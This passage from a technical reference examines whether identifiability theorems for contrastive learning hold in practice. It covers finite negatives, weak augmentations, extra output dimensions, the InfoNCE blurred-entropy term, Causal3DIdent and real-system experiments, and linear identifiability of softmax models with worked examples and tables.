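Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that their "theory holds asymptotically and at the global optimum", whereas in practice one has a finite sample, a non-convex optimisation problem and an approximation to the entropy. Reizinger and colleagues add initialisation to these differences between theory and practice, and report that identifiability theory has almost no finite-sample analysis. They name work by Lyu and Fu on nonlinear ICA as one of the few exceptions.

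Of these omissions, the finite number of negatives probably matters least. Wang and Isola proved that with M negatives, InfoNCE minus log M differs from its limit by at most a constant times 1/√M. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026) improves the rate to 1/M. With the 6,143 negatives in von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulation, 1/√M is 0.013 and 1/M is 0.00016, though the constants can be large at low temperatures. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient also converges, so for a given encoder the direction of the training step approaches its limit too. Finite negatives matter more for measuring mutual information, since *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log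 K with K candidates.

Whiteley bounds the difference between the training loss on a finite sample and the population loss. The bound holds for all encoders in a class whose outputs change only moderately when their weights change, so it doesn't require an exact minimiser. It also levels off as the number of negatives, k, grows, whereas an earlier bound contained a factor of √k. The bound can show that an encoder with a low training loss has a low population loss, but it doesn't show whether a low population loss means that the encoder has found the right factors.

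Limited capacity can completely change what an encoder learns. In the earlier example, objects have a size c with density 2c and a uniform brightness s that is redrawn in the second view. The alignment-plus-entropy loss is 0.19 for returning c, 0.17 for returning s and 0 for the minimiser, c². If the encoder can compute only linear functions of size and brightness with values between 0 and 1, it can't compute c², and the best it can do is return s or 1 − s. Every training run that reached this restricted minimum would learn the same representation up to a reflection, so statistical identifiability would hold. Structural identifiability would fail, because the representation would contain no content.

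Real architectures differ in less extreme ways. Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder, each with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The convolutional network had the highest linear-probe accuracy under all three sets of augmentations they tried, followed by the vision transformer and then the fully connected network. The gap between the convolutional and fully connected networks widened when they left out cropping. A theorem about all global minimisers cannot explain these differences in accuracy.

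The theorems also leave out how hard the optimum is to find. Cai, Zhang and colleagues show that, with the alignment term's landscape held fixed, a version of the contrastive objective is strictly convex in the distribution of representations and so has a single best distribution. But training adjusts the network's weights, and the objective is generally non-convex in those weights.

The proofs don't depend on the size of the margin, the difference in loss between a right encoder and a wrong one, because an exact minimiser is right however small the margin is. The next two examples measure the margin, using this reference's own calculations rather than published results.

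### A margin that vanishes with weak augmentation

Let an object's size c and the scene's brightness s be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observation be x = (c, s). The augmentation keeps the size and changes the brightness by a random amount between −d and d. The theorem requires a smooth density for this change, so we assume the density's edges are slightly rounded. The encoder has one output.

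The encoder g(x) = c has an alignment term of 0 and an entropy of 0, so its loss in Theorem 4.4 is 0, the minimum. The encoder g(x) = s ignores the size entirely. Its outputs are also uniform, so its entropy is 0 too, and its whole loss comes from alignment:

L = E[(s − s′)²] ≈ d²/3

where the approximation ignores a small correction for brightness values close to 0 or 1. With d = 0.1 the loss is 0.0033. With d = 0.01 it is 0.000033.

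The theorem holds for every positive d, because it only requires that brightness can change slightly in either direction. The exact minimisers are always c and 1 − c, but as d shrinks, the loss of an encoder that contains only style gets arbitrarily close to theirs. The same is true of any encoder with uniform outputs that change at most K times as fast as the brightness, since its loss is at most about K²d²/3.

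If the augmentation redrew the brightness from scratch, the alignment term would be exactly twice the output variance that brightness causes at a fixed size, so a small loss would mean that brightness causes little of this variance. With d = 0.1, by contrast, the encoder g(x) = s has a loss of only 0.0033 even though brightness accounts for all of its output variance.

A smaller margin also requires more data. Suppose an analyst compares g = c with g = s by estimating the entropy of n outputs from the gaps between neighbouring values. Chance variation in the comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.14/√n. Reducing this to the margin of 0.0033 takes about 120,000 images, and reducing it to the margin at d = 0.01 takes over a billion. A smoother estimator would need fewer images, but the margin would shrink in the same way.

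### One output too many

Theorem 4.4 assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables. In another example, c and s are as before, but the augmentation redraws the brightness completely and the encoder has two outputs between 0 and 1.

A smooth encoder that depends only on c now traces a curve through the unit square as c varies. A curve has no area, so the outputs have no density on the square, their entropy is −∞, and the loss is infinite. Any smooth encoder with a finite loss must therefore depend on style, which is the opposite of what the theorem guarantees when the number of outputs is right. For example, the encoder g(x) = (c, s) has an entropy of 0 and a loss of E[(s − s′)²] = 1/6.

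Other encoders have lower losses. For example, an encoder can divide the square into ten horizontal strips, with size determining the strip and the position along it, and brightness determining only the height within the strip. The outputs still fill the square evenly, but a change in brightness now moves them a tenth as far, so the loss falls to 1/600. Using more strips brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0, and smoothing the turns between strips can add an arbitrarily small amount. No smooth encoder reaches 0, because that would require both perfect alignment and finite entropy. The loss therefore has no minimiser among smooth encoders, and a theorem about all such minimisers would be vacuously true.

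The encoder with ten strips retains the brightness completely, so an ideal nonlinear regression would recover it with an R² of 1, but a linear regression would have an R² of 0.01. A researcher who computed only the linear score would wrongly conclude that the encoder had discarded the style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues varied the number of encoder outputs in their simulation with five content and five style variables. With fewer than five outputs, the encoder learned a mixture of the content variables. With a single output, the R² for content was about 0.2 when all factors were independent, roughly the share of five independent variables that one number can explain. It rose to about 0.4 when the content variables depended on each other. With more than five outputs, the encoder also learned style, which the paper again attributes to the entropy term.

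Nobody knows the right number of outputs for real images, because it depends on the augmentations. The researchers used eight outputs throughout their experiments with rendered scenes, and found that most results changed little with other choices.

### InfoNCE and the blurred entropy

The researchers trained these encoders with InfoNCE, whose second term only approximates entropy. Wang and Isola point out that on a finite dataset this term is a kernel estimate of the entropy. Such an estimate replaces each output with a bump of probability, adds the bumps to get a smooth density, and computes the entropy from that density. The temperature τ sets the width of the bumps. For outputs on an ordinary sphere, the average cosine between a point drawn from a bump and the bump's centre is 0.93 at τ = 0.07, which corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. At τ = 0.5 it is 0.54, or about 57 degrees,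 so each bump covers a large part of the sphere.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues give the exact form of the limit with infinitely many negatives, for spheres and similar spaces. If q is the distribution of the outputs and q_τ the same distribution after blurring, the second term equals, up to a constant,

−H(q) − KL(q ‖ q_τ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. InfoNCE therefore favours outputs that change a great deal under blurring, such as tight clusters and thin curves, more than the true entropy would. The paper proves that the extra term vanishes as τ tends to 0, for encoders whose outputs have a continuous density that is positive everywhere. Training uses a fixed temperature. Whiteley describes a related effect: at a high temperature, the encoder's model of partners has to stay close to the overall distribution of the data, whatever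 the encoder.

The weak-augmentation example, with d = 0.1, adds style to the earlier comparison between an encoder with uniform outputs and a steep one, at τ = 1 and with minus the squared distance as the similarity. The limiting losses are:

| Encoder's output | Loss in Theorem 4.4 | InfoNCE minus log K |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | −0.151 |
| s | 0.003 | −0.148 |
| Near 0 if c is below ½, near 1 otherwise | Very large | −0.380 |
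| Near 0 if s is below ½, near 1 otherwise | Very large | −0.330 |

When the two encoders have the same form, the InfoNCE loss is still lower for content than for style. The margin between c and s is now d²/(3τ), so a lower temperature widens it. But at this temperature the loss is also lower for an encoder that outputs only whether the scene is dark or bright than for one that outputs the object's exact size. At τ = 0.1, the size encoder has the lower loss.

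The loss margin also depends on the output space. If the encoder places c around a circle and uses cosine similarity, its outputs are perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, so it minimizes both InfoNCE terms. The same encoder with s in place of c has a loss about 0.13 higher at τ = 0.5 and d = 0.1. That margin is larger than 0.0033, but it also shrinks in proportion to d² when d is small.

The example with one output too many changes more. Blurring gives even a thin curve a positive density, so an encoder that contains only content has a finite loss. With the brightness redrawn completely and τ = 1, the values are:

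| Encoder's two outputs | Loss in Theorem 4.4 | InfoNCE minus log K |
|---|---|---|
| c and a constant | ∞ | −0.151 |
| c and s | 0.167 | −0.135 |
| Ten strips, with s as the height within the strip | 0.002 | −0.300 |
| c alone, along a curve that winds finely through the square | ∞ | −0.302 |

Adding s to c lowers the loss in Theorem 4.4 from infinity to 1/6 but raises the InfoNCE loss at every temperature. A freshly drawn brightness is no more similar to the true partner's brightness than to a negative's, so it only adds noise to the comparison.

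A more general argument shows that no encoder whose output depends on style can exactly minimize InfoNCE. Because content varies continuously, some function of content alone, possibly a very jagged one, has exactly the same output distribution as any such encoder. This function leaves the comparison with negatives unchanged and makes the two views agree perfectly, so its loss is lower. The argument holds for any number of output dimensions, any temperature and any number of negatives.

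The style in von Kügelgen and colleagues' larger representations therefore needs a different explanation from the one the entropy term suggests. Their augmentation added noise to the old style values instead of drawing new ones, so the partner's style still resembled the original and helped the encoder identify the partner. In the two-output example with d = 0.1 and τ = 1, adding s to c lowers InfoNCE by 0.148. Winding the content through the extra dimensions would lower it slightly more, but a network would have to learn a much more complicated function. Their networks either could not represent such a function or did not learn it in training, and their encoders kept some style.

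## Do real augmentations and real data meet the assumptions?

In the theorems, an augmentation changes the hidden factors from z to z′, whereas SimCLR's augmentations act on pixels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues connect the two by defining z′ as f⁻¹(t(x)), where t is the pixel operation. Reizinger and colleagues list this step among the gaps between theory and practice, and say that the usual simple distributions of z′ cannot capture heavy crops.

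### Changing pixels and changing factors

The definition z′ = f⁻¹(t(x)) makes sense only if f could have produced the altered image t(x). Suppose a renderer gives each object a single hue. Colour distortion then creates combinations of colours that the renderer cannot produce, so f⁻¹(t(x)) does not exist. An analyst can add factors to the model until it describes the distorted images too, but some function of the added factors may then stay the same in both views. That function would count as content even if the analyst did not intend it to.

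An operation on pixels can also change several factors together. Turning a photograph by 90 degrees changes both the orientation of the object and its place in the frame, yet the object's distance from the centre of the image stays the same. This violates the content-style theorems' condition on how style may vary, so a perfectly aligned encoder can keep the distance from the centre even though the engineer regards position as style. Likewise, a shift of all the hues in an image by the same amount preserves the difference between the object's hue and the background's. (SimCLR also turns some views grey, which removes the difference as well.)

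### Causal3DIdent

Von Kügelgen and colleagues built a dataset, Causal3DIdent, that can be used to compare pixel operations with direct changes to the factors. It contains rendered images of seven classes of object: teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse and head. Ten continuous factors set the object's position and rotation, the spotlight's position, and the hues of the object, spotlight and background. The factors depend on each other; for example, a hare tends to take on the colours of its surroundings.

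The encoder was a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with eight outputs and the InfoNCE loss. In some runs the two views came from SimCLR's operations on pixels. In others the researchers changed chosen factors at random and looked up the rendered image whose factors came closest. "Large" crops keep at least 80% of the image's area, and "small" crops keep anything from 8% to all of it. The averages over three random seeds were:

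| How the views differ | Class, accuracy | Object position, R² | Spotlight position, R² | Background hue, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Hue factors changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Position factors changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
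| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Position and hue factors changed | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion broadly removes the hues, and crops broadly remove the object's position, as their names suggest. Neither operation changes the object's class, so class should be content in every row. A linear classifier did find the class every time the researchers changed the factors directly. But its accuracy was surprisingly low with colour distortion alone, at 0.42, and with small crops alone it was 0.14, which is chance level for seven equally common classes.

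These numbers conflict with the theorem in a second way. Adding an alteration can shrink the content but not enlarge it, because whatever stays the same under both alterations stays the same under each. If class is content under large crops with colour distortion, it is also content under large crops alone. Yet accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.97 when the researchers added the distortion.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the encoders relied on shortcuts. With crops alone, background hue is enough to match most views to their partners, and the encoders recovered it perfectly. With colour distortion, the extra colour variation may have introduced new invariant features that the encoders learned instead of class.

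Class is easily displaced by a continuous feature that both views share exactly, such as background hue. An encoder that outputs only the class can rule out six in seven of the candidates, which lowers InfoNCE by at most log 7, or about 1.95. The continuous feature can leave far fewer candidates, and once only a few have nearly the right hue, knowing the class adds little. The paper suggests something similar about content in general, that the encoder can do without some of it when the number of negatives is limited.

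The last layer of the network accounts for only part of the problem. From a hidden layer with 100 units, a linear classifier predicted the class with an accuracy of 0.71 under colour distortion and 0.43 under large crops. Barlow Twins showed a similar pattern, with accuracies of 0.48 for colour distortion, 0.17 for large crops and 0.87 for the two together.

The table also shows that cropping differs from changing the position factors. Changing the positions and hues removed the spotlight's position almost completely (R² of 0.07), while small crops with colour distortion preserved it (0.93). A crop moves the object within the frame but leaves the direction of the light and the shadows unchanged.

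Even with clean changes to the factors, the encoder did not recover all the content. When only the hues changed, the object's rotation should have been content, but its R² was 0.30. The dataset makes rotation depend on class, and the published distributions imply that class alone predicts rotation with an R² of 0.28. The encoder had therefore learned almost nothing about rotation beyond what the class implied. That run had no mismatched augmentations, so they can't explain the failure.

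### Crops that miss the object

The theorems assume that the mixing function is invertible, so that each view determines all its factors. But a crop that covers 8% of a photograph of a dog on a lawn may show only grass. The same patch could have come from a photograph of a cow, so the dog can't be recovered from that view. The same problem occurs in ordinary photographs when one object hides another.

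Invertibility matters here because perfect alignment is transitive across views. An encoder with zero alignment loss must give the whole picture of the dog and the whole picture of the cow the same output as the patch of grass. It therefore gives the dog and the cow the same output, even when they are fully visible. By the strict definition, the animal is style, and only what every crop shows, such as the colour of the ground, is content.

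This is another possible explanation for the small-crop row, in which the background hue had an R² of 1.00 and everything else was lost. If colour distortion then removes the hue as well, strictly speaking hardly any content is left, yet accuracy reached 1.00 in that setting. InfoNCE doesn't require partners to agree exactly. At its optimum, the similarity reflects how likely two views are to belong together, and two views that both show a cow are more likely to be partners than a view of a cow and a view of a hare. When no exactly shared feature remains, a factor that is often visible in both views becomes useful for recognising partners, but the content-style theorems have no category for such a factor.

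In the model, an engineer's choice of augmentations defines the content, but in practice the engineer can't tell from the list of augmentations what the encoder will keep. When von Kügelgen and colleagues added image rotations to small crops and colour distortion, the linear R² for background hue rose from 0.00 to 0.34, even though a third augmentation can't add content under the model's definition. They attribute this to each augmentation having less effect when three are used together, and to two of the three encouraging the encoder to keep the hue. They advise caution about using augmentations to isolate a particular factor, because the side effects are hard to foresee.

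### Discrete factors

Object class also violates the assumption that all factors are continuous. The proof that minimisers ignore style relies on changing a style variable slightly, which is impossible for a variable with five separate values. Daunhawer and colleagues suspected this was why their text encoders retained the phrasing of captions.

Discrete content causes a different problem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe class as the only content left when crops and colour distortion act together. An encoder that kept only the class would have just seven different outputs, whose entropy is −∞, so its loss in Theorem 4.4 would be infinite. The theorem therefore can't explain why an encoder would isolate the class. The trained encoders didn't isolate it, because they also kept the object's rotation, with an R² of 0.56 for small crops and 0.74 for large ones, well above the 0.28 that class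 alone explains. Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect their results to extend to discrete factors but leave the proof to future work.

### Factors that change by different amounts

Rusak and colleagues, in *InfoNCE*, object to both main models of augmentation. In the sphere model, every factor changes by the same typical amount, while in the content-style model, each factor either stays exactly the same or is free to vary. Real augmentations fall between the two, changing some factors more than others. A strong crop changes some factors drastically, blurring moderately changes an image's sharpness, and colour distortion hardly affects its edges.

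Their model keeps the sphere and the uniform distribution of random items, but gives every factor its own concentration λᵢ:

p(z′ | z) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)²)

A factor with a large λᵢ barely changes between partners, which makes it similar to content, and a factor with a small λᵢ is similar to style. The matching loss, AnInfoNCE (for anisotropic InfoNCE), is InfoNCE with the similarity

−Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′))²

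where training adjusts the weights λ̂ᵢ along with the encoder. If one factor has a weight of 25 and another has a weight of 5, a difference of 0.2 in the first counts as much as a difference of 0.45 in the second.

Theorem 3.1 says that at the minimum h is an orthogonal map that mixes only factors with equal concentrations. The first half of the proof resembles that of the sphere theorem. At the optimum the similarity must match the true distribution of partners, so

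Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ (hᵢ(z) − hᵢ(z′))² = Σᵢ λᵢ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)² for all z and z′.

Only a linear map can satisfy this, and a linear map that takes the sphere to itself is orthogonal. The map must also turn one set of weights into the other, which an orthogonal map can do only by reordering axes, flipping them, or rotating axes that have the same weight. If all the concentrations λᵢ differ, the encoder recovers each factor separately, up to order and sign. AnInfoNCE therefore benefits when factors change by different amounts, because this distinguishes axes that the original sphere model leaves interchangeable. But the λᵢ must be finite, so the theorem doesn't cover factors that never change.

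In simulations with ten factors, five had one concentration and five another. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups well over a wide range of values. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered the more stable group but not the other, for which linear R² was about 0. The researchers then replaced the random mixing function with the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a few numbers. They had trained the autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ten different concentrations between 5 and 50, linear R² was 0.997 for AnInfoNCE and 0.774 for InfoNCE.

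### More information, lower accuracy

Rusak and colleagues then trained on real photographs, using SimCLR's augmentations. Nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, so they measured how often a linear classifier could tell whether a view had been altered in a particular way, such as by converting it to grey or changing its contrast. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A small network called a projection head sits between the encoder and the loss during training, and engineers usually discard it afterwards.

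| Dataset and layer | Loss | Class accuracy | Alterations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, encoder | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, encoder | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, encoder | AnInfoNCE, outputs of any length | 83.2% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, encoder | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, encoder | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, after projection head | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 53.0% |
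| ImageNet, after projection head | AnInfoNCE | 26.7% | 57.1% |

In every comparison, AnInfoNCE preserved more information about the augmentations but made classification worse. The largest drop in accuracy, from 57.7% to 26.7%, was after the projection head, which produces the output the theorem describes. The detection score is an imperfect measure of recovery, because a representation can record that a view was turned grey without recording more about the original scene.

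To find the cause, the researchers returned to the digits and changed only how they made the views. When they sampled partners from the assumed distribution of factors, AnInfoNCE recovered all the factors without losing accuracy. When they used crops, flips and blurring instead, AnInfoNCE had a linear R² of 0.44 and an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.34 and 0.97 for InfoNCE. The results on Causal3DIdent were similar. With SimCLR's augmentations, AnInfoNCE had a higher nonlinear R² than InfoNCE (0.65 against 0.51) but lower accuracy (0.84 against 1.00). When the researchers changed the factors directly, both losses reached an accuracy of 1.00, and R² was 0.94 for AnInfoNCE and 0.24 for InfoNCE.

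They conclude that the augmentations are mainly responsible, because theLOSS assumes a different distribution of partners from the one they produce. When they mapped augmented digits into an autoencoder's factor space, an image's partners didn't form a single bell-shaped cloud, and along some axes they had two separate peaks. A random mirror flip is one simple way to get two peaks, because each image is either flipped or not.

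A second mismatch is that the theorem assumes the same distribution of inputs in training and in use, but SimCLR trains on augmented images and engineers apply the encoder to unaugmented ones. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart 99.1% of the time on MNIST, 99.2% on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on ImageNet. In simulations, recovery got worse as the training and test distributions became easier to distinguish.

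The loss in accuracy disappeared on Causal3DIdent when the researchers used one augmentation at a time. With colour jitter alone, AnInfoNCE raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.98 and the nonlinear R² from 0.41 to 0.85. (Von Kügelgen and colleagues' accuracy of 0.42 came from a stronger distortion that also removed colours.) But a single augmentation works poorly on photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 48.6% with colour jitter alone. Rusak and colleagues suspect that one weight per factor is too simple to describe several augmentations at once, and that a richer description would make the theorem harder to prove.

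### Real systems with known factors

Rendered images have no sensor noise, and the programmer knows exactly which factors exist. The factors are also known in a few real systems. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used photographs from one of them, the MPI3D-real dataset, which has over a million images of objects moved by a robot arm. Colour distortion doesn't move the arm, so the arm's position should be content. The encoder recovered its horizontal position with an R² of 0.60 and its vertical position with an R² of 0.42. A network trained with the correct positions got 0.99 and 1.00 from images with the same distortion, so those images still contained the information.

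Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three identifiable methods on an optical bench. Light from red, green and blue lamps passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and sensors along the way measure its brightness. The five factors are the settings of the three lamps and the angles of the two polarisers. The optics are simple enough that the researchers could train a small network to imitate them and produce noise-free synthetic images for comparison. None of the methods is SimCLR, but they rest on similar theorems. The researchers chose the distribution of the factors to suit each method, and the only thing they could not control was how the factors produced the observations.

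The first was a contrastive method that Simon Buchholz and others published in 2023. It compares ordinary data with data from interventions on each factor. Its mean correlation coefficient was 0.89 on the synthetic images and 0.29 on the real ones. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The method assumes that the same five settings always give the same image, but lamp flicker and camera errors change the image slightly each time. The theory behind the method allows for noise that is added to the image, but the noise on the bench depends on the polariser angles.

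The second was Yao, Xu and colleagues' method for several partial views, which recovered the lamp settings from the camera image, the lamp current and two brightness sensors. It succeeded even though the theorem's assumptions were not met, since different lamp settings can produce similar current and brightness readings. The method then failed on what looks like an easier problem, the camera image paired with a sensor that measures a polariser's angle almost directly. The sensor's encoder learned the angle but the image encoder did not, although a supervised network with the same architecture could. The results on synthetic images were about as bad, so noise was not the main obstacle.

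Noise hurt the first method more than the second, plausibly because the second can treat noise that differs between views as one more style variable, while the first has no comparable place for it. If the factors and the noise together determine the image, and the image determines both, then the mixing function is invertible again and, by the theorem, a minimiser should discard the noise.

The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the experimenter records which factor they changed at each step. The average R² between each factor and the part of the representation assigned to it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on synthetic data. Gamella and colleagues could not determine why the scores were so low. They distinguish failures of the assumptions from failures of optimisation, and their results point clearly to the assumptions only for the first method. The other two may have failed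 because of the choice of architecture or the finite sample.

After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, the researchers revised the paper to clarify that the bench itself meets the invertibility assumption. Reflections at the edge of the image reveal each polariser's angle.

### Do approximate assumptions give approximate recovery?

No real dataset will satisfy these assumptions exactly, but defenders of the theorems can reply that none has to if small violations cause small errors. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that real data are unlikely to match the distribution their loss assumes. In their simulations, linear recovery survived most mismatches in the distributions of partners and random items, but it dropped sharply once random items were more tightly concentrated than partners. Matthes and colleagues report similar results for rendered images of a single object, where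 all but one of their contrastive losses had R² values close to the theoretical optimum even though the assumptions were partly violated.

In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations, the distributions had the wrong shape or width, but every factor still changed by the same typical amount. When Rusak and colleagues made half the factors vary more than the other half, InfoNCE completely failed to recover the half that varied more. InfoNCE therefore seems to tolerate distributions of the wrong shape or width much better than factors that change by different amounts, which is what crops and colour distortion produce.

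How gradually recovery appears to degrade also depends on the score used. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that DCI-D, a standard measure of whether factors are separated, can be perfect for a representation that has lost nine of ten factors. An R² averaged over all the true factors avoids this flaw because every lost factor lowers it.

Whether small violations cause small errors is also a mathematical question, and the answer differs between theorems. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show that some identifiability results break down under arbitrarily small violations. In one such result, Gaussian factors are identifiable up to a linear map if the mixing function is piecewise linear, that is, made of flat pieces. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including the spiral map,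 which leaves the distribution of Gaussian factors unchanged. Data mixed by a very close piecewise linear approximation of the spiral map therefore look almost the same as unmixed data, and the two can be distinguished only by assuming that the pieces are perfectly flat.

A variational autoencoder was started from the correct answer, the approximate spiral and its inverse, but training moved it to a plain rotation of the data. The theorem was true, but the signal it relies on was too weak to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions.

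Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the mixing function is close on average to a local isometry, the factors are identifiable up to a linear map and a small error. A local isometry is a map that preserves small distances, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. If the factors are also independent and not Gaussian, linear ICA can approximately separate them. The result concerns single observations, with no positive pairs, and it still assumes exact independence and unlimited data. Buchholz and Schölkopf argue that mixing into very many dimensions, as when a few factors determine thousands of pixels, may be close to isometric, because random directions in such spaces are nearly perpendicular.

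## Do nearly optimal models learn nearly the right representation?

Theorems about exact minimisers are informative about trained encoders only if small errors in the loss and in the assumptions have small effects. If an encoder's loss exceeds the minimum by δ, its representation should differ from the right one by at most some r(δ) that goes to zero as δ does. This bound should also be small enough to be useful at values of δ that training can reach.

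No single r(δ) can work for every augmentation, because an encoder that captures only style comes arbitrarily close to the minimum as the augmentation gets weaker. For a fixed augmentation and kind of model, the answer varies. The most precise results are for models that end in a softmax.

### Linear identifiability of softmax models

A softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a model gives each input x a representation g(x) with M coordinates, gives each possible answer y an output vector w(y), and predicts

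p(y | x) = exp(g(x)·w(y)) / Σ exp(g(x)·w(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a classifier the answers are classes, and in a language model they are the possible next tokens. In contrastive predictive coding, the method that introduced InfoNCE, they are the candidates, and a network computes their output vectors. DIET also belongs to this family.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. The theorem's span condition requires both the representations g(x) and the differences between output vectors to span the full M-dimensional space, so there must be at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2, an early language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and representations of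 at most a few thousand dimensions.

The proof is short. Let (g, w) and (g′, w′) be two models with equal probabilities, and pick a reference answer y₀. The logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) is the same in both models, and the denominators cancel, so

(w(y) − w(y₀))·g(x) = (w′(y) − w′(y₀))·g′(x).

By the span condition, there are M answers for which the differences w(y) − w(y₀) are linearly independent. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix W, and the corresponding differences from the other model as the rows of W′. Then W g(x) = W′ g′(x), and W is invertible, so

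g(x) = A g′(x), with A = W⁻¹W′.

If A were not invertible, all the vectors g(x) would lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, which the span condition excludes.

The theorem compares two models with each other, so it establishes what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. It applies to the true factors if one of the models is the process that generated the data, as in the simple model of DIET with items on a sphere. The other model's excess cross-entropy loss then equals the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and its own. For near-minimisers, the question is whether a small KL divergence implies nearly equal representations, up to a linear map.

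### Close predictions from unrelated representations

Nearly optimal models do not always learn nearly the right representation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any ε > 0, one can construct two models with a KL divergence below ε whose representations are far from linearly related.

For example, suppose a model with two-dimensional representations has four labels, cat, dog, ship and truck, whose output vectors have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's output vector. A second model swaps the output vectors for dog and ship, along with the representations of dog and ship images. No linear map relates the two models' representations, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and the representations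 of cats and ships are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

For an image of a cat, both models give the label "cat" a score of ρ. They disagree about the rest: the first gives dog a score of 0 and ship −ρ, and the second does the reverse. When ρ is large, both labels have almost no probability in either model, so the disagreement hardly affects the KL divergence, which is

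ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ).

This is 0.13 for ρ = 3 and 0.001 for ρ = 9. The representations are the same in both cases.

Nielsen and colleagues measured similarity with the mean canonical correlation. Canonical correlation analysis finds the direction in each representation that correlates best with a direction in the other, then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found. The average of these correlations is 1 if the representations are invertible linear functions of each other and 0 if they have no linear relation. For the four labels above it is 0.5. For the models in their simulation it was almost zero:

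| Length of the output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A corollary shows that when every input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations. No model reaches zero on such data, because a softmax with finite scores never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. The loss therefore has no exact minimiser, so a guarantee about exact minimisers would not apply to any model.

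Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10. They gave the representations only two dimensions so that they could plot them. Images with the same label formed clusters, and some clusters changed places between training runs. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

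But the KL divergence between the two models' distributions was about 1.1, nearly as large as their losses. The models made quite different predictions that were about equally good. The pair therefore shows that models with similar losses can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal distributions can.

In another experiment, wider networks had predictions and representations that were closer to each other. Closeness of predictions was measured by a distance designed for this purpose. The inputs were points in the plane, and each label depended on the point's direction from the origin. The researchers trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. The loss does not explain why the wider networks were more similar, so the cause probably lies in what wide networks tend to learn.

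### Distances that do control the representation

The KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it nearly ignores unlikely labels. A distance that gives these labels more weight can be a better guide to whether two models have similar representations. The distance in the 2025 paper compares the models' log-probabilities after rescaling each label's values by how much they vary across inputs. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. A dissimilarity of 1 is already enough for the comparison to fail, so with two dimensions the bound is informative only for ε below 0.25. The distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

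Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. A model's logits are its scores g(x)·w(y), shifted so that they average zero over the labels. The squared logit distance is the sum over labels of the squared difference between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs. If it equals d², then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

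where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the M directions available to them. The bound is plausible because the logits are a linear function of the representation. If they agree, the representations must agree up to a linear map, except in directions that hardly affect the logits.

In the four-label example, the squared logit distance is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ. Longer output vectors make the KL divergence smaller but do not make the logits closer relative to their variance.

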